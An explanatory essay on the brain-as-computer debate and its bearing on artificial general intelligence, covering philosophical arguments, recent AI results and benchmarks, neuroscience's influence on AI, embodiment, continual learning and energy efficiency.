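In The Transmitter's December panel discussion, the host asked how brains compute and whether neuroscientists should use the word "computation" for brain activity at all. The guests came from different sides of the field. Pitkow runs the Lab for the Algorithmic Brain at Carnegie Mellon University and looks for mathematical principles behind behaviour. Favela contributed to Kelty-Stephen and colleagues' search for alternatives. Pessoa argues in *The Entangled Brain* (2022) that brain regions interact too closely for anyone to assign each a separate function.

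Critics of the metaphor are now also developing alternatives. Middlebrooks (2026), in *Marco Facchin explores the ever-shifting landscape of neuroscience theory and philosophy*, reports on a workshop called Beyond Neuro-computationalism, where speakers explored other ways to explain cognition. According to the notes to Middlebrooks, in *Brain Inspired*, most neuroscientists use "computation" more or less casually for whatever the brain might be doing. Some defenders of the metaphor are trying to make their claim more precise. In The Transmitter's *What makes computation possible in brains?* (2026), the MIT neuroscientist Nima Dehghani tries to define formally how computation can arise in a physical system such as a brain.

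## What the debate means for building general intelligence

People who disagree about whether the brain is a computer often also disagree about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a single system with roughly the full range of a person's intellectual abilities. Sceptics sometimes argue like this:

1. Brains are not computers.
2. Intelligence depends on what brains do.
3. So computers cannot be intelligent.

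Optimists argue the opposite:

1. Brains are computers.
2. Any computer can do what any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. So a machine can do whatever makes a brain intelligent.

### What the two arguments need

The sceptical argument relies on the claim that intelligence depends on what brains do. Few would deny this if it means only that people think with their brains, but something else might still produce the same abilities in another way. Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, probably runs no algorithm, yet van Gelder himself described a computing device that could do the same job. To rule out intelligent computers, sceptics would have to argue separately for the much stronger claim that nothing can be intelligent unless it works like a brain.

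Optimists are right that all universal computers can, in theory, compute the same functions. But their argument also requires that nothing involved in human intelligence goes beyond what a computer can compute. Richards and Lillicrap's claim that brains are computers doesn't establish this, because they call something a computer if it could compute every computable function. That sets a minimum on what a brain can do, but no maximum. A clerk who can follow any set of instructions meets the definition, but she might be doing something other than computing when she notices a mistake in them.

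Anyone who accepts the maximum doesn't need to claim that brains are computers. The membrane voltage in the Hodgkin-Huxley model changes continuously rather than in discrete steps, but a program can calculate it to any desired precision. If the rest of the brain can be simulated this way, a program could in principle work out what a person would say or do next, whether or not the brain itself computes. The simulation would produce real answers to questions, even though simulating a hurricane produces no real rain.

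*Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) treats it as an open question whether computation can capture all of cognition. But it points out that nobody has proved that any real physical process is uncomputable, because the existing proofs all assume some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision.

Even if the optimists are right, their argument doesn't show what resources general intelligence would need or how to build it. For example, a machine could look up its replies in a table with a sensible reply to every possible message of 100 characters, made up of 26 letters and a space. Looking up a reply is a computable procedure, so this machine is possible in theory. But the table would need 27¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁴³, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Knowing that a better program exists also doesn't help anyone find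 it.

### Does a machine have to copy a brain?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith supply the premise that the short sceptical argument lacks. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the brain.
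3. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to predict its behaviour.
4. So AGI is impossible.

Rapaport, who has worked on AI for decades, rejects the claim that emulation is the only way to build general intelligence. He distinguishes emulating a process, which means doing the same thing in the same way, from simulating it, which requires only the same results. A child who multiplies by repeated addition simulates one who uses long multiplication, but doesn't emulate her, because they get the same answers by different methods. Most AI researchers want the results. There is also no standard brain to copy, and people's abilities vary, so a machine would only have to come within the human range.

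The claim about mathematics is weak too. Landgrebe and Smith show at most that existing kinds of mathematics fail, and Rapaport notes that one of their sources on complex systems calls such systems algorithmic. Landgrebe and Smith also ask for more accuracy than intelligence requires. Human drivers cannot predict traffic perfectly, and a self-driving car would be worth having if it caused fewer serious accidents than they do.

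### A new use for an engine block

The strongest principled case for a limit does not assume that machines must copy brains. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that living things do something that no algorithm can. Their argument uses the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to a creature with goals. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. The argument goes roughly like this:

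1. General intelligence includes finding new affordances, as when someone stops a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow from another. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts, but knowing that it holds down paper doesn't tell anyone that it will open a coconut.
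3. An algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and rules that its designers provided, directly or by implication, and with combinations of these.
4. So an algorithm cannot discover a truly new affordance.
5. It also has no reason to look for one, because only a living thing, which has to maintain itself, has goals of its own.
6. So AGI is impossible as long as AI consists of algorithms.

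Roli and colleagues argue that giving the algorithm a body doesn't help. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and its only tool is an engine block that it uses as a paperweight. By moving around at random, it may find out that the block is hard, has sharp corners, and has moved to the left, but it has no way to know that only the first two facts matter. If the solution takes several steps and none before the last brings visible progress, the robot can succeed only by luck.

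An algorithm may not need a list of an engine block's uses, though Roli and colleagues are right that nobody can write a complete one. Nobody can list all the products of two whole numbers either, yet a short program can calculate any of them. Similarly, a program that could predict what happens when hard things hit brittle ones could assess a use that wasn't given to it. Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could deduce the coconut trick from facts about sharp corners and breakable shells, but they say this would not count as a discovery. However, people also need to know something about corners and shells before they think of the trick.

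The claim that designers fix an algorithm's categories is also doubtful. They do fix the robot's camera pixels and motor commands, much as growth fixes the photoreceptors in a person's eye, but that does not limit the person to a fixed set of concepts. Networks trained on photographs form categories for shapes that no programmer described. Roli and colleagues reply that people still choose the training data and the score that training improves. That is true, but evolution and upbringing also shape what an animal notices and finds rewarding.

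A 2019 experiment at OpenAI shows how hard it is to test the claim made by Roli and colleagues. Bowen Baker and colleagues trained simulated players at hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers eventually learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to get over the walls. The researchers had not known their simulated world allowed this. Riding the box looks like a new affordance, but Roli and colleagues would say the trick was already implicit in the rules of the simulation. If they count everything a program does as implicit in its rules, no behaviour could show that a machine had made a discovery.

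They partly accept this, conceding that it may be impossible to distinguish real agency from a good enough imitation by experiment. They prefer their own account because it also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves. But an imitation that finds new uses whenever a person would is enough for someone asking whether a machine could be generally intelligent. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) similarly defends the view that creativity is an ability we can recognise without knowing how it was acquired.

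The point about goals is harder to dismiss. Roli and colleagues go too far when they say that inputs entirely determine what an algorithm does, leaving no role for its own history. Even the two-neuron network responds differently depending on what it has already received. But no language model has to find food or rebuild its parts to keep existing. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) argues that organisms make themselves and can therefore set their own goals, and lists this as the first basic difference between living and algorithmic systems. The difference is real, but it seems to concern whether a machine has goals of its own more than what it can do.

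Roli and colleagues also conclude that computers cannot reproduce everything organisms do. If so, even the best possible simulation of a living cell must miss some process, and no experiment has found such a process. They acknowledge that their argument applies only to algorithms, and that machines built from living cells might avoid this limit.

### Intelligence without a brain's design

When Roli and colleagues wrote their paper, they could say that each AI success was limited to a narrow field. A program that planned tasks usually could not recognise faces. By late 2026, a single model could write software, interpret photographs and do advanced mathematics.

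Mathematics was also one of their main examples of what algorithms cannot do. They quoted Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem and compared his work to stumbling around in a dark room until he found the light switch. They argued that such an insight is not algorithmic. In November 2026, AI made possible a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also cites a version of the more general hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

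Roli and colleagues could answer that a proof is only a path through a formal system whose rules people had already set, but this is equally true of Wiles's proof. If a machine can find such a path by combining known elements, a mathematician's feeling of sudden insight is not evidence that no algorithm could have made the discovery.

The machines behind these results have little in common physically with a brain. They run on digital chips, and their units are far simpler than neurons. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, a network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. So even very difficult intellectual work does not require brain-like parts.

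Kelly and colleagues, at Google, looked for weaknesses in AI models by collecting questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They made three close variants of each question, which gave 136 families of four, and asked each of 18 models every version six times.

The best five models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured the chance that a model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this much stricter measure, the five models averaged about 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

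People make mistakes on these questions too. They got 91% of the original versions right, even after Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three out of four people could answer. Someone who made mistakes at random at that rate would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. Human mistakes are probably not random, and nobody gave people the repeated test, so the results don't show whether people or the best models are more consistent.

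They do show that different tasks are hard for people and for models. Among the candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and the manipulation of symbols, while the models did worst on vision. Misread images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. In some cases a model miscounted objects, and in others it mistook a position or direction. Longer reasoning hardly helped with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on the strict measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision.

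Another 8% of the wrong answers came from treating an unfamiliar question as a familiar one. A model might give the standard answer to a well-known riddle even though someone had changed the crucial detail, or answer as if a false premise were true. This is a little like the failure that Roli and colleagues predicted, since the answer does not account for what is new about the situation. But people make this mistake too. When asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who answered named a real treaty.

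Abilities like these do not settle whether a machine is conscious, meaning whether it has any experiences. In 2026 the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that people tend to assume intelligence and consciousness go together because they do in humans, although intelligence is about what a system does and consciousness is about what it feels. He thinks consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case a program could match every human ability and feel nothing. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* raises a related puzzle. A digital computer, unlike a brain, can easily pause or run at a different speed. Slowing a network to one step a day would not change its answers, but someone who believed it was conscious would have to explain what happened to its experience between steps.

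### What AI took from neuroscience

A machine can be intelligent without closely resembling a brain, and its design can still draw heavily on brain research. The units in today's networks descend from McCulloch and Pitts's model of a neuron. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections between neurons grow stronger with use. His idea helped inspire Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, a machine that learned by adjusting the weights of its connections. The layers in convolutional networks came from Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, grew partly out of research on animals.

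Some of these ideas were useful even though they were poor descriptions of the brain. Cobb told Quanta Magazine that McCulloch and Pitts's framework was "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. Engineers could still build on it, because their networks didn't have to match the brain to work. This is another reason we can learn little about what computers can do from a dispute about the brain.

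Other important ideas came from elsewhere. Backpropagation, the usual method for calculating how each weight in a network should change to reduce the network's errors, was not directly based on neuroscience. The origins of transformers, the networks behind most language models, are less clear. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each word in a text should affect its processing of the others. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) says that attention in the brain loosely inspired attention-based networks. But Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who wants neuroscience and AI to work together more closely, has also remarked that transformers resemble little he would expect to find in a brain. AI seems to have borrowed the general idea of selecting what matters, but not the biological mechanism.

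DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a leading professional at the board game Go in 2016, is a good test of how much neural codes in particular have contributed to AI. According to *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, the program's designers specified its goals, how it plans, how it learns and how it interacts with its surroundings, and none of this fundamentally depended on neural coding. Lillicrap co-wrote that commentary, and he and Richards later argued that brains are literally computers. So someone can think the brain is a computer and still think studying its codes is a poor way to build AI.

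AlphaGo did use convolutional networks, so it owed something to research on the visual cortex, though not to the study of what particular spikes mean. According to the commentary, useful codes can also appear without anyone designing them. Some networks trained to navigate develop units that resemble grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. In these cases, researchers chose the goal and the learning method, and the code developed during training.

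The neuroscientist Renato Duarte has since tried to measure the exchange between neuroscience and AI by analysing which papers cite which. The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) presents his conclusion that the link is real and growing but narrow. Neuroscience mostly receives tools from AI, while much of what AI receives from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte thinks the mechanisms behind AI's recent achievements draw surprisingly little on neuroscience.

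Two replies on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page give neuroscience more credit. One argues that citations miss the people who carried ideas between the fields. The objection is fair because Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and counting citations would not show how that training influenced the company. The other reply points to the growing number of AI papers inspired by the brain, and to design choices in current systems that parallel supposed properties of the brain. The parallels are weaker evidence, because engineers may have reached the same solutions independently.

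David Sussillo has worked in both neuroscience and AI. He worked on the study of monkeys choosing by colour or motion, and he has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with him, presents the two fields as having diverged. AI may do more for neuroscience in the short term than neuroscience does for AI, though neuroscience may still offer lessons for AI in the long term.

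### Bodies

In 2022 Zador and 26 colleagues, including Richards, Lillicrap and Sussillo, argued that AI needed new ideas from neuroscience. At the time, AI could beat anyone at chess but could not walk to a shelf, take down the chess set and put out the pieces. The group proposed an "embodied Turing test", which would compare a machine's behaviour in the physical world with an animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers could start with the abilities of worms and flies and work up to those of primates.

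They reasoned that animals had been moving around and finding food for hundreds of millions of years before anyone thought abstractly, so if AI could match a mouse's ability to deal with the world, the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be much smaller. AI has since reached the frontier of mathematics without first learning to forage or build a nest, so abstract reasoning does not have to depend on an animal's physical skills as they suggested. However, language models learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have gained some of the benefits of those skills indirectly.

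Robots have improved too. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that an autonomous drone had won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested robots in homes that were not in their training data. The robots could put dishes in the sink or tidy a bedroom, though they sometimes failed. These systems depended mainly on reinforcement learning, demonstrations and large networks, not on copying particular brain circuits.

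The project closest to the 2022 proposal is probably a virtual rat. In 2024 Diego Aldarondo and colleagues, including Bence Ölveczky, who had signed the proposal, trained a network to make a simulated rat's body move as real rats do. The network's activity predicted activity in two movement areas of the real rats' brains better than any measurement of the rats' movements did. The result helps explain the brain, but the virtual rat was copying recorded behaviour and did not have to survive. A beaver has to choose branches, work in moving water and repair the dam when it leaks, which is much harder than racing round a known course or loading a sink.

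### Learning without forgetting

Animals also keep learning throughout their lives, usually without losing what they already know. Artificial networks often do lose it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It can happen even in a single unit that multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose training on task A has set both weights to 1, so that when both inputs are 1, the unit correctly outputs 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the correct output is 0. Training on task B lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the second at 1, so the unit now outputs 1 on task A instead of 2.

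| Weights | Answer to task A (should be 2) | Answer to task B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, after training on A | 2 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, after further training on B alone | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 2, after training on both together | 2 | 0 |

Training on B alone changes only the first weight, because the second input is 0 and doesn't affect the error. The unit learns B but gets worse at A, even though one pair of weights would have worked for both.

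Developers can reduce the problem by mixing old examples with new ones. They also generally keep a language model's weights fixed while people use it, so the model uses new information from its input without storing it in its weights. The brain may do something similar to mixing examples during sleep, when the hippocampus replays patterns of activity from recent experience. Quanta Magazine reports that neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy's team at Newcastle University theorizes that artificial networks would be better at learning continuously if they had an equivalent of neuromodulators. These chemicals spread across brain regions and adjust how circuits behave over seconds or minutes.

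### Energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Zador and colleagues compare this with the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in its first 30 years, so the training took as much energy as about 190 brains use in that time. But millions of people can share one trained model, while each person has to learn everything separately. As Quanta Magazine notes, it is also unclear whether a fair comparison should include the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain.

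The gap is much smaller when a trained model answers a question. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 43 seconds. Many people would need longer than that to write the answer. Models that reason at length use more energy. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Neon produced an average of nearly 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per question, on questions that typically took people about a minute.

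Part of the brain's advantage comes from its neurons firing rarely. A neuron uses far more energy when it fires than when it is silent, and even very active neurons are silent more than 90% of the time. The brain also avoids much of the von Neumann bottleneck, which makes conventional chips slower and less energy-efficient. Neuromorphic chips imitate one or both of these features. In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that such chips were more efficient than ordinary ones but far less useful, partly because they were hard to train. Researchers are still working on them. In *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Mihai Petrovici explains how they could make AI and brain simulations run faster and use less power.
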